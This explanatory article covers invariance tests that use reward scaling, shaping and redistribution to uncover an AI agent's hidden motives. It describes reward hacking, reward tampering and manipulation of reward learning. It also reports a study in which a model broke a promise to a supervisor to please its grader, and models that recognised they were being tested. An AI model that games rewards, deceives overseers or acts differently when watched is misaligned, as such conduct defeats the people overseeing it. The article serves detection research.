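# Testing AI agents for misaligned incentives with reward changes that should not affect behaviour

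## What an invariance test is

An invariance test is a way to find out what drives an AI agent's choices. A tester changes the agent's rewards in a way that should not affect its behaviour, then compares what the agent does before and after. Suppose a delivery robot in an office block earns 10 points on the step that brings a parcel to the right door and loses 1 point on every other step. An engineer then multiplies both numbers by ten, so that a delivery earns 100 points and every other step loses 10. The job is the same, and a delivery still earns ten times as many points as any other step loses. If the robot now takes a different route, the new numbers have affected it in a way that the job does not explain.

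The cause may be mundane, such as software that handles large numbers badly. But the robot may also have another source of points, which the engineer did not multiply because she did not know about it. Telling these cases apart is the hard part, and there is no established tool for it yet. Ideas for building one come from decision theory, software testing, the mathematics of reward functions and recent experiments on language models, though most of that work addressed other problems.

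### Rewards, returns and policies

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, usually describe a job like the robot's as a Markov decision process. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. The robot's state is its position, its load and its battery charge. Its actions are the moves it can make. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, including the chance that the lift is out of order. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, regardless of how the robot reached that state. The reward function assigns a number to each step, which consists of a state, an action and the next state. A policy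 is the robot's rule for choosing actions in each state.

The sum of rewards over a whole run is the return. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Suppose γ is 0.9. A route through the lobby that delivers the parcel on the third step has a return of −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2, and a route through the loading bay that delivers it on the fifth step has a return of about 3.1. A robot that maximises return goes through the lobby. If every reward is multiplied by ten, the returns become 62 and about 31, and the robot still goes through the lobby. Because lifts break down and corridors fill up, a policy's return varies from run to run, so the robot has to maximise the expected return, which Skalse and colleagues call the policy's value.

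### Why the unit is arbitrary

This arithmetic rests on an older result about utility, the number that decision theorists use to represent how much someone wants an outcome. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive these numbers from a person's choices between lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with three holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok must be 3/4. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok must be 4. The new numbers are four times the old ones plus one, and any choice the traveller could make would fit both sets equally well.

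Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant is a positive affine transformation. The conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit is one too, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) points out. The general theorem, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate for agents that act over time, puts four conditions on preferences:

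- Completeness: the agent can rank any two lotteries, if only as equally good.
- Transitivity: its preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: mixing the same third outcome into two lotteries does not change which of them it prefers.
- Continuity: for any outcome that lies between a better and a worse one, some mixture of the better and the worse is exactly as good.

An agent meets all four conditions if and only if it ranks options by the expected value of some utility function *u*, which is unique up to positive affine transformations. Replacing *u* with *au* + *b*, where *a* is positive, does not change the order of the options, because the expected value of *au* + *b* is *a* times the expected value of *u*, plus *b*.

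For an invariance test, it is not enough that a reward change keeps the outcomes in the same order, because the best choice can still change. An even chance of 2 or 4 averages 3, so it beats an even chance of 0 or 5, which averages 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but the second gamble now averages 5 and becomes the better choice. An engineer who raised only the robot's largest reward would therefore be giving it a different task.

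Adding a constant to the reward at each step can change which behaviour is best. Utility in the theorem applies to a whole history, while a reward function assigns reward step by step. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, about how preferences carry over when the same step comes before two different histories, and prove that the agent then has a per-step reward that is unique only up to a positive scale factor, with no freedom to add a constant. Suppose the engineer adds 3 points to every step and the robot's run ends on delivery. The lobby route now returns 14.3 and the slower loading-bay route 15.4, because the longer trip collects the bonus more often. If every run lasted equally long, the bonus would be the same for all routes and would not change their ranking. Multiplying every reward by ten preserves the ranking even when run lengths differ.

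### Four motives

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the preferences belong to whoever is choosing. Bowling and colleagues also consider the case where a designer holds the preferences and a separate agent does the maximising. The agent may then maximise something the designer did not have in mind. The intended reward is the reward function that expresses what the designers want, which in the robot's case is for parcels to reach the people who ordered them. The robot's computer cannot observe that directly, so the engineer uses a proxy reward, which the robot receives whenever it scans a parcel outside the right door. Below, "motive" means whatever the robot's choices tend to increase, and there are at least four candidates.

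The robot may simply be doing the intended task.

The agent may be working for the proxy, in which case it will scan a parcel at the door and drive off with it still on board if that saves time. Raising the proxy reward without serving the intended one is called proxy exploitation, or reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies that the functions rank in opposite order. In their example, a household wants three rooms clean and values them equally, but rewards its robot only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen under the proxy, but lower under the true reward. If the proxy covers both the attic and the bedroom, the pair is not hackable, even though the proxy still leaves out the kitchen.

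The robot may instead be trying to raise the reward signal itself. It could rewrite the program that counts deliveries, or hold a picture of a doorstep in front of its own camera. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the reward process, and separates interference with the reward function from interference with the information it receives. It does not count merely gaming a reward function as tampering. Skalse and colleagues find that boundary imprecise and treat tampering as a special case of hacking, since a reward function could in principle penalise tampering if its effects showed up in the state. The boundary is still worth keeping for testing, because a reward that the robot writes for itself would not necessarily grow when the engineer multiplies the official one.

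The fourth motive is available only to an agent that is still learning its reward function. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent advises. Banking brings the child 10 points and medicine brings 1. If the mother is sure to answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. The paper calls a learning process riggable when the agent's actions can shift the reward function it can expect to end up with. A delivery robot that must ask a supervisor whether to carry letters or furniture is in the child's position if it knows which supervisor will say letters. Below, "manipulation" means this kind of steering.

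The four robots usually look the same from the outside, because carrying parcels to the right doors satisfies the people upstairs, triggers the scanner and earns points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) makes the same observation about language models. The automated process that scores a model's outputs is called its grader. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that pursues the grader's judgement behaves exactly like one that pursues the intended objective. Watching the model for longer won't show which of the two it is pursuing, so the tester has to change something.

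### From a theorem to a test

Rescaling payoffs is useful for this purpose because the correct size of the reaction is known in advance. In theory, multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive constant should not change behaviour at all. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial language models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other although both do better if neither does. They multiplied all the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Earlier work had shown that language models react to the order of examples in a prompt, to its formatting and to its language, but any of those might change behaviour for a legitimate reason, and no theory predicts how large the change should be. Han and colleagues know of no earlier study that tested payoff rescaling against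 a prediction of zero change across a wide range of models and languages.

If an agent maximises the expected sum of certain rewards, and nothing else affects its choices, then multiplying those rewards by ten should not change its behaviour. If its behaviour does change, at least one of these two assumptions is false, but the test does not show which. Han and colleagues note that they predict zero change only for an agent whose whole utility is the stated payoffs and whose choices do not depend on the form of the numbers. Their prompts describe a criminal interrogation, and the stakes in that story do not grow tenfold when the payoffs do, so an agent that also responds to the story could change its behaviour.

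A robot without the suspected incentive can fail the test for the same reason, which is a false alarm. Suppose its maker built in a fixed penalty of 5 points for draining the battery, in a part of the code that the engineer never touched. The penalty was worth half a delivery before the change and is worth a twentieth of one afterwards, so the robot starts to take a shorter route up a steep ramp that it used to avoid. The opposite error is a missed case, in which an agent with the suspected incentive passes. The robot that scans parcels and drives off with them passes because multiplying the proxy by ten doesn't change the reward for driving off relative to everything else.

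The test also has two practical requirements. First, the change has to reach the agent. A trained policy that no longer receives rewards will behave the same however the reward function is changed, so its unchanged behaviour isn't evidence of anything. The tester must therefore retrain the agent, use an agent that plans with the reward function directly, or alter what the agent reads or believes about its rewards. Second, the tester needs repeated runs, because many policies are partly random and one changed route means little. Han and colleagues collected 200 ten-round games for each model at each payoff scale.

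### The precedent in software testing

Programmers have used a similar argument since the 1990s. Testing a program normally requires an oracle, a way to decide whether an output is correct, but for many programs no oracle exists or using one is impractical. The usual solution is metamorphic testing, which *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) traces to work by Chen. The tester checks a relation between the outputs of several runs, without knowing the correct output for any of them. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) gives the simple example of a program that adds two numbers, which must return the same result for (a, b) as for (b, a).

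In *Gimitest*, Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a reinforcement-learning policy for Cart Pole, a standard exercise in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Nobody can say what the correct move is in every position, but it is reasonable to expect that a policy that copes with a leaning pole will also cope with one that leans less. They looked for pairs of starting positions where the policy succeeded from the harder position and failed from the easier one, and found more than 100. They also stress that satisfying such relations is necessary but not sufficient for correctness, so a policy can satisfy every relation the tester lists and still be bad.

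An invariance test on rewards also needs an argument linking the change in behaviour to a motive, which metamorphic testing does not supply. When the Cart Pole policy drops the easier pole, the failure is a defect whatever its cause, but the delivery robot's new route may be perfectly good, and the tester cares about it only as a clue to a motive.

### Two senses of "should not matter"

The strength of that further argument depends on why the change should have no effect. Multiplying every reward by ten makes no difference to any agent that maximises reward, whatever the reward is. Potential-based shaping, which adds a bonus for progress, makes no difference either. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that this shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount. An agent that reacts to such a change is not strictly maximising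 the reward that the tester rescaled or shaped. The reaction counts as much against the assumption that the agent is a maximiser as against its motives.

Other changes are irrelevant only to an agent with the intended motive. Suppose the robot learns that the building manager checks deliveries only on the ground floor. If it is working for the recipients, it will keep serving the fourth floor, but if it is working for the manager's approval, it will start to skip that floor, which is sensible given that motive. The prediction that behaviour will stay the same rests on the designers' account of what the robot is for, not on a theorem. If the behaviour does change, this points to a particular wrong motive much more directly than a reaction to multiplied rewards could.

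Højmark and colleagues used a change of belief like this one to test for reward-seeking, which means choosing actions according to beliefs about what the grader rewards. They trained copies of a model on invented documents, some implying that the grader rewards finishing the task and others that it rewards honesty. They then made the model choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and completing its task. A late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The result is harder to explain as general suggestibility because the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference each time, so a model that followed its developers would have broken the promise more often when the grader rewarded honesty.

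An invariance test can still miss cases. Some models that Højmark and colleagues examined recognised the set-up as a test, and one reasoned that it should side with the users because the graders would reward that.

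## Reward changes that leave behaviour unchanged

Multiplying every reward by ten does not change the delivery robot's task, and neither do several less obvious changes. Reward functions related by such changes form a reward equivalence class, a set of reward functions that lead to the same behaviour under a stated assumption about how an agent chooses actions based on reward. The assumption matters because the class is larger for a robot that always takes the best action than for one that only usually does.

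Scaling the reward by a positive constant c, so that R₂ = cR₁, multiplies every policy's expected return by c and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A negative c would reverse the ranking.

### The shaping theorem

An agent that earns points only at the end of a long task may wander for a long time before it earns any. Engineers therefore often add rewards for progress, a practice known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which of these extra rewards leave the best policy as it was. Their answer uses a potential, a number Φ(s) for each state s, which works like height on a hillside. A step from state s to state s′ earns the discounted height of the new place minus the height of the old one:

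$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

To see what this does to the return, add up the extra rewards along a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second step, after one step of discounting, contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later join. After n steps only the two ends remain:

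$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the run never ends, γⁿ shrinks towards zero, and so does the first term, because a finite set of states has a highest and a lowest potential. The new return is therefore the old return minus Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose where it starts, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. The argument also holds from any state the agent reaches later. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) points out that shaping therefore preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones. A policy that fell two points short of the best before the change still falls two points short afterwards.

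The proof doesn't depend on the probabilities with which one state leads to another, so the engineer can shape the robot's reward without knowing how often the lift breaks down. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward may make a worse policy look best. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, credits Porteus with an earlier version of the theorem from 1975, and Devlin and Kudenko with a 2012 extension to potentials that change over time.

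Shaping also doesn't change the behaviour of an agent with a second, hidden source of reward. Such an agent maximises the sum of its official and hidden returns, and shaping shifts that sum by Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Unchanged behaviour under shaping is therefore no evidence that the hidden source is absent. Multiplying the official rewards can change the agent's behaviour, because it changes their weight relative to the hidden ones.

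### Circling for bonuses

A small example shows what goes wrong when a progress reward lacks this form. An agent moves between two rooms, A and B, with γ = 0.9. From A it can also leave for the goal, which pays 4 points and ends the run, and no other step pays anything. The designer would like the agent to see more of room B, so she adds a bonus of 1 point for each step from A to B. An agent that walks back and forth forever collects the bonus on every second step:

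$$1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.81} \approx 5.26$$

That is more than the 4 points for leaving, so the best policy is now to circle and never reach the goal.

The plain bonus rewarded the agent for moving from room A to room B but did not penalize it for going back. Suppose the designer instead uses potentials of 0 for room A and 1 for room B. Moving from A to B then gives a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and moving back gives 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. The move back comes one step later, so it is discounted to −0.9, and the round trip adds up to zero. The agent leaves for the goal, as it did before the change.

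Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into the same problem with a simulated cyclist that had to learn to balance and ride to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning points on half of each circle and losing none on the other half. Klassen simplifies the case to a row of positions in which the cyclist loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at the goal. With a bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal, one step forward and one step back earn 2 − 1 = 1 point. Without discounting, the cyclist can earn unlimited points by repeating this. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each position towards the goal, a step forward still earns 2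 points, but a step back loses 4. Together they lose 2 points, as they did without the bonus.

This was proxy exploitation, but any competent maximiser would have done the same with those rewards. If an engineer adds a plain progress bonus to a working agent's reward and the agent starts going in circles, the engineer learns that the bonus was faulty but learns nothing about what the agent was pursuing before.

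### When the run ends

The proof of the shaping theorem assumes that the run never ends, so the discounted value of the last potential shrinks to zero. If the run stops after n steps, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) stays in the return, and its size depends on where and when the agent stopped. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* therefore requires a potential of zero in every terminal state (a state in which a run ends). In the two-room example, suppose the designer gives the goal a potential of −5. Leaving from A now gives a return of 4 + 0.9 × (−5) = −0.5, while circling still gives 0, so the agent stays inside forever. For tasks without discounting, Klassen also sets the potential of the end state to zero, and assumes that every policy eventually reaches that state.

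The same condition explains when it is safe to add a constant to every reward. Take a potential that has the same value k in every state. Each step then earns γk − k, which is (γ − 1)k. To add a constant c to each step, set

$$\Phi(s) = \frac{c}{\gamma - 1}$$

Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a constant shift is a special case of shaping. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, adding 3 points to the reward at every step is the same as shaping with a potential of −30 in every state. If the run never ends, every policy's return rises by 30, the discounted value of 3 points a step forever.

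The delivery robot's run ends when it hands over the parcel. A proper shaping reward would set the potential at that point to zero, so the last step would earn 0.9 × 0 − (−30) = 30 points, while every earlier step would earn 3. Both routes would gain 30 points, taking the lobby route from 6.2 to 36.2 and the loading-bay route from 3.1 to 33.1, so the lobby route would still score higher. When the engineer simply added 3 points to every step, the last step earned only 3 of those 30 points. The other 27 are the discounted value of the 3 points per step that the robot would have kept collecting if it had stood at the door forever. The slower loading-bay route came out ahead because the robot lost those points on delivery.

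An engineer who wants to add a constant to the reward must therefore check whether the agent can influence when the run ends. If it can, the engineer should expect that even a robot with no motive except the stated reward may change its route.

### Moving reward between lucky and unlucky outcomes

Rewards can depend on what happens after an action as well as on the action itself. Suppose the robot calls the lift, which arrives 80% of the time and is out of order the other 20%, and the call costs 1 point either way. The engineer changes this so that the robot loses 2 points when the lift arrives and gains 3 when it does not. The average is 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 3 = −1, the same as before. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* introduces the name S′-redistribution for a change of this kind, where S′ stands for the next state. The condition is that the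 expected reward of each action in each state stays the same:

$$\mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R_1(s,a,S')\right] = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R_2(s,a,S')\right]$$

Redistribution works because an agent's expected return from taking action a in state s is the expected value of R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′), where V is the value of carrying on from the next state. The reward affects this return only through its average over next states. An agent that maximises expected return therefore has no reason to change its behaviour, but a risk-averse agent does, since the engineer has turned a sure loss into a gamble. Redistribution also allows any reward for steps that cannot happen, such as driving through a wall.

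Unlike shaping, redistribution depends on the exact probabilities. If the lift actually arrives 70% of the time, calling it loses the robot 0.5 points on average after the change, and a robot that used to take the ramp may now wait for the lift. If the lift is repaired so that it always arrives, each call loses 2 points. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves that wherever the real probabilities differ from the assumed ones, a redistribution that is harmless under the assumed ones can give an action any average reward.

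Shaping can change the optimal policy if the designer is wrong about the agent's discount factor. In the two-room example, suppose the designer believes that the agent discounts by 0.9 and sets potentials of 0 for A and 20 for B. The step from A to B earns 18 points and the step back loses 20, so she calculates that a lap is worth 18 − 0.9 × 20 = 0. If the agent actually discounts by 0.8, a lap is worth 18 − 0.8 × 20 = 2, and circling forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.64), or about 5.56. The agent therefore keeps circling instead of taking the 4 points. Skalse and Abate prove that even a small mismatch can change the optimal policy. For any two different discount factors, some pair of reward functions differs only by shaping under one but has different optimal policies under the other, provided that the agent's actions have some effect on where it goes.

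This is a practical problem for testing because the engineer may know the discount factor γ in the training code but not how far ahead the finished agent looks. If the agent reacts to shaping, it could just be because she used the wrong γ.

### The whole ranking or only the top

Scaling, shaping and redistribution all preserve the full ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in a fixed environment with a fixed discount factor, two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of these changes turns one into the other.

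The proof first counts how often a policy takes each possible step, giving later steps less weight. A policy's expected return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for its step, so it is a linear function of the counts. Two linear functions that put the policies in the same order must be related by a positive affine transformation, meaning that the new value is *a* times the old value plus *b*. Scaling the reward gives *a*, and shaping with a potential of −*b* in the starting states gives *b*. The remaining case is pairs of reward functions that give every policy the same value. Counting dimensions shows that these pairs differ only by redistribution and by shaping that averages zero over the starting states.

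The count also shows how freely a tester can change the rewards. A world with two states and two actions has eight possible steps, each with its own reward. Redistribution accounts for four of the eight dimensions and shaping for two more, which leaves a plane. Scaling changes only the distance from the origin in that plane, so the ranking of all policies depends on a single angle. The tester can change the eight rewards in any way that keeps this angle fixed.

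She has more freedom still if she only cares about which policies are best. Suppose she fines the robot 20 points for entering the loading bay. That route falls from 3.1 to −16.9, which is worse than standing in the street forever at −1 point a step, a policy worth −10. The lobby route is still the best at 6.2, so a robot that always takes the best route behaves as before, although two of its worse options have changed places. The general form of such a change is an optimality-preserving transformation. It requires a function ψ, with one value per state, such that

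$$\mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\psi(S')\right] \le \psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action was already optimal under R₁. If the condition holds, then ψ(s) is the largest value that any action can reach in state s, which is the equation that defines the optimal values under R₂. It has only one solution, so ψ must be those optimal values, and the actions that reach them are the ones that were best before. Skalse and Abate show that, except in a world with one state and two actions, there are always reward functions that agree on the best policies and disagree about the rest.

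This wider class of changes is less useful for testing than it looks. An engineer can build one only if she already knows the best actions in every state, and with a complex agent she usually does not. Real training also often stops short of the best policy, which is why *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* suggests preserving the whole ranking. A robot that has learned a mediocre route may well respond to a change in how the mediocre routes rank against each other.

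The same paper contains a catalogue of which changes leave which quantities alone, covering more than twenty objects that one can compute from a reward function. Several entries matter to a tester who looks at something other than actions:

- An agent's estimates of the return from each action, its Q-values, survive redistribution but move under shaping, by −Φ(s) in each state. A tester who reads these estimates from inside the agent will see them change even though the agent behaves as before.
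- The advantage of an action, meaning its Q-value minus the value of the state, survives both changes, because the two shifts cancel.
- Recorded runs give no information about rewards for steps that the agent can never reach, so the engineer can change those freely.
- Preferences between lotteries over whole runs, the kind that von Neumann and Morgenstern studied, survive scaling and also shaping, as long as all possible starting states have the same potential. A policy cannot choose its starting state, but someone who compares whole runs may be comparing runs with different starts.

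### Agents that sometimes take worse actions

Many agents choose partly at random, and this changes the class. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes better actions more often, with probabilities

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{T}\right)$$

where A(s, a) is the advantage of the action, worked out as if the agent would act optimally afterwards, and T is a temperature. At a high temperature the agent chooses almost at random, and at a low one it nearly always takes the best action.

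Suppose the delivery robot commits to either the lobby route or the loading-bay route at the entrance, with returns of 6.2 and 3.1, and that its temperature is 10. It takes the lobby 58% of the time. When the engineer multiplies every reward by ten, the gap between the routes grows from 3.1 to about 31, and the robot takes the lobby 96% of the time. The robot has no hidden source of points and is still doing the same job, so if the engineer treats it as a perfect maximiser, she will record a false alarm.

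The fine on the loading bay has a similar effect. It would not change a perfect maximiser's behaviour, but it raises this robot's share of lobby trips from 58% to 91%.

Shaping and redistribution do not affect the robot's choices because neither changes the advantages. Skalse and Abate prove that, for a Boltzmann-rational agent at a fixed temperature, these two changes and their combinations are the only reward changes that leave behaviour unchanged.

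They prove the same for a maximum-causal-entropy agent, which maximises its return plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. The bonus is a weight α times the entropy of its action probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Multiplying the rewards by c gives the agent the objective c × reward + α × entropy. Dividing this by c does not change what maximises it, and leaves reward + (α/c) × entropy. Multiplying the rewards by ten therefore affects behaviour in the same way as dividing α by ten. Shaping lowers all the agent's entropy-adjusted Q-values in state s by Φ(s). The action probabilities depend only on the differences between these values, so shaping does not change the probabilities.

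The engineer can still use scaling on such agents if she changes the prediction. For the Boltzmann-rational robot, the logarithm of the odds between two actions is the difference in their advantages divided by the temperature, so multiplying the rewards by ten should multiply this logarithm by ten. The odds of lobby to loading bay were 1.36 to 1 before the change and should be 1.36 to the tenth power afterwards, or about 21.7 to 1, which is the 96% above. A move to 80% instead, or away from the lobby, would need another explanation. If she controls the temperature, she could also raise it tenfold together with the rewards and predict no change. The rule about odds does not carry over directly to maximum-causal-entropy agents in tasks with several steps, because their values also include the expected randomness of their later actions, but raising α by the same factor as the rewards works for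 them too.

### Language models with a KL penalty

Companies that train language models with reinforcement learning usually do not let the model chase reward without restraint. They add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new model's probability for a response and the reference model's. It is zero when the two models agree. For a prompt x and a response y with reward r(x, y), training aims at

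$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where β sets the weight of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the solution. Define a candidate policy by

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r and putting the result back into the objective turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum.

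Both results about rewards follow from the formula. Multiplying the reward by *a* turns r/β into *a*r/β, which has the same effect as dividing β by *a*. Adding an amount f(x) that depends only on the prompt multiplies every numerator and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), so the factor cancels and the policy stays the same. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) restates this as a lemma: rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt belong to one equivalence class and have the same optimal policy. The offset corresponds to −Φ(s₀) in the shaping theorem, with the prompt as the starting state.

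For example, a prompt might have two possible answers, which the reference model gives 90% and 10% of the time. The grader awards 0 points to the common answer and 1 point to the rare one, and β is 1. After training to the optimum, the model gives the rare answer 23% of the time. If the engineer multiplies the grader's scores by ten and trains again, that share rises to 99.96%, the same as if she had cut β to 0.1. If she instead adds 5 points to both original scores, the share stays at 23%.

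According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), as the penalty weight β approaches zero, the model concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the reference model could produce. Scaling rewards up heavily therefore pushes a model towards whatever the grader scores highest, including responses that score well by mistake. A model can begin to exploit a flawed proxy after its rewards increase tenfold simply because the penalty is now too weak, relative to the rewards, to prevent it.

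*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) points out that training with a KL penalty generalises training with an entropy bonus, which helps to explain why scaling the reward affects behaviour here. The KL penalty can be split into an entropy bonus and a reward for responses to which the reference model assigns high probability, both with weight β. The model being trained therefore has a second source of reward that the engineer did not scale, and it reacts to scaling for the same harmless reason as the robot with the built-in battery penalty.

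The formula also predicts how scaling the rewards should affect behaviour, which is more useful than simply predicting "no change". If the engineer multiplies the rewards and β by the same factor, the whole objective is multiplied by that factor and the optimum does not change. If she scales only the rewards, two responses with equal reward should keep the relative odds that the reference model gave them. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026), which applies statistical physics to language-model agents, derives this property for responses at the same reward level. Scaling alone therefore cannot explain a shift in the relative odds of two responses that the grader scores equally.

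Training for more rounds can have the same effect as scaling up the rewards. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* finds that when each round of optimisation starts from the result of the last, the distribution in round m matches a single optimisation against the original reference model with β divided by m. This happens because each round multiplies the odds by another factor of exp(r/β). Ten rounds therefore have the same effect as one round with rewards ten times as large, so an engineer who compares two models needs to train both for the same number of rounds.

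All these predictions concern the exact optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) cautions that common training algorithms such as PPO and GRPO only approximate this objective. During learning, they can respond to scaled or shifted rewards in ways the formula does not cover.

### Which changes affect which agents

The table assumes that the engineer has the right discount factor and transition probabilities, and that temperatures and penalty weights stay fixed. For the language model, each generated token counts as a step, and rewards are not discounted.

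| Change to the reward | Agent that always takes a best action | Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy agent | Language model at the optimum with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply every reward by a positive c | No effect | Less random, as if the temperature or entropy weight were c times smaller (for c above 1) | Further from the reference model, as if β were c times smaller (for c above 1) |
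| Add a constant to every step, in a run that never ends | No effect | No effect | Does not arise, because responses end |
| Add a constant to every step, when the agent can end the run | Can change behaviour | Can change behaviour | Favours longer responses if the constant is positive |
| Add an amount that depends only on the starting state or prompt, once per run | No effect | No effect | No effect |
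| Potential-based shaping, with zero potential in terminal states | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Redistribution over next states | No effect | No effect | Does not arise, because each token fixes the next state |
| Optimality-preserving transformation outside the classes above | No effect | Can change behaviour | Can change behaviour |

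## What behaviour reveals about the reward behind it

A tester often cannot read an agent's reward function and can only observe its behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a branch of machine learning, infers rewards from behaviour. Biologists have used it to study animals, and engineers use it to teach machines tasks whose rewards are hard to write down. If a tester could compute the delivery robot's reward from its routes, she would know its motive and would not need an invariance test.

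Any IRL method needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a policy follows from a reward. Write f(R) for the policy that an agent with reward R adopts under the model f. If two rewards give the same policy, no amount of watching will separate them. Skalse and Abate therefore describe what behaviour reveals by listing the changes it conceals. A model f determines the reward up to a set T of transformations if

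$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \iff R_2 = t(R_1) \text{ for some } t \in T$$

The smaller T is, the more an observer can learn. This definition supposes perfect data, meaning that the observer knows the agent's whole policy.

### What different agents give away

If a robot always takes a best action, its behaviour determines the reward only up to optimality-preserving transformations. The tester learns that the lobby route is best, but not whether it is better by 3 points or 300. Even this requires the robot to sometimes take each of its equally good actions. Skalse and Abate prove that if it always picks the same one, the tester cannot always work out which policies are optimal.

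Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy agents reveal more because their mistakes also give information about the reward. Their behaviour determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution, which is enough to recover the ranking of all policies. For example, the robot with temperature 10 chose the lobby over the loading bay at odds of 1.36 to 1, so the gap between the two returns is 10 × ln 1.36, or about 3.1 points. A tester who does not know the temperature learns only the ratio of the gap to the temperature.

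All of this assumes that the agent discounts exponentially, by the same factor at every step. Hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt), fits human choices better. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate hyperbolic discounting with someone who can buy a gym membership (−1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so she prefers it to going home, which is worth 0. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

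What she does depends on how she handles this reversal. A resolute agent keeps to the original plan and exercises. A naive agent buys the membership and then goes home instead of exercising. A sophisticated agent foresees that she would go home and never buys the membership, so an observer could easily conclude that she sees no benefit in exercise.

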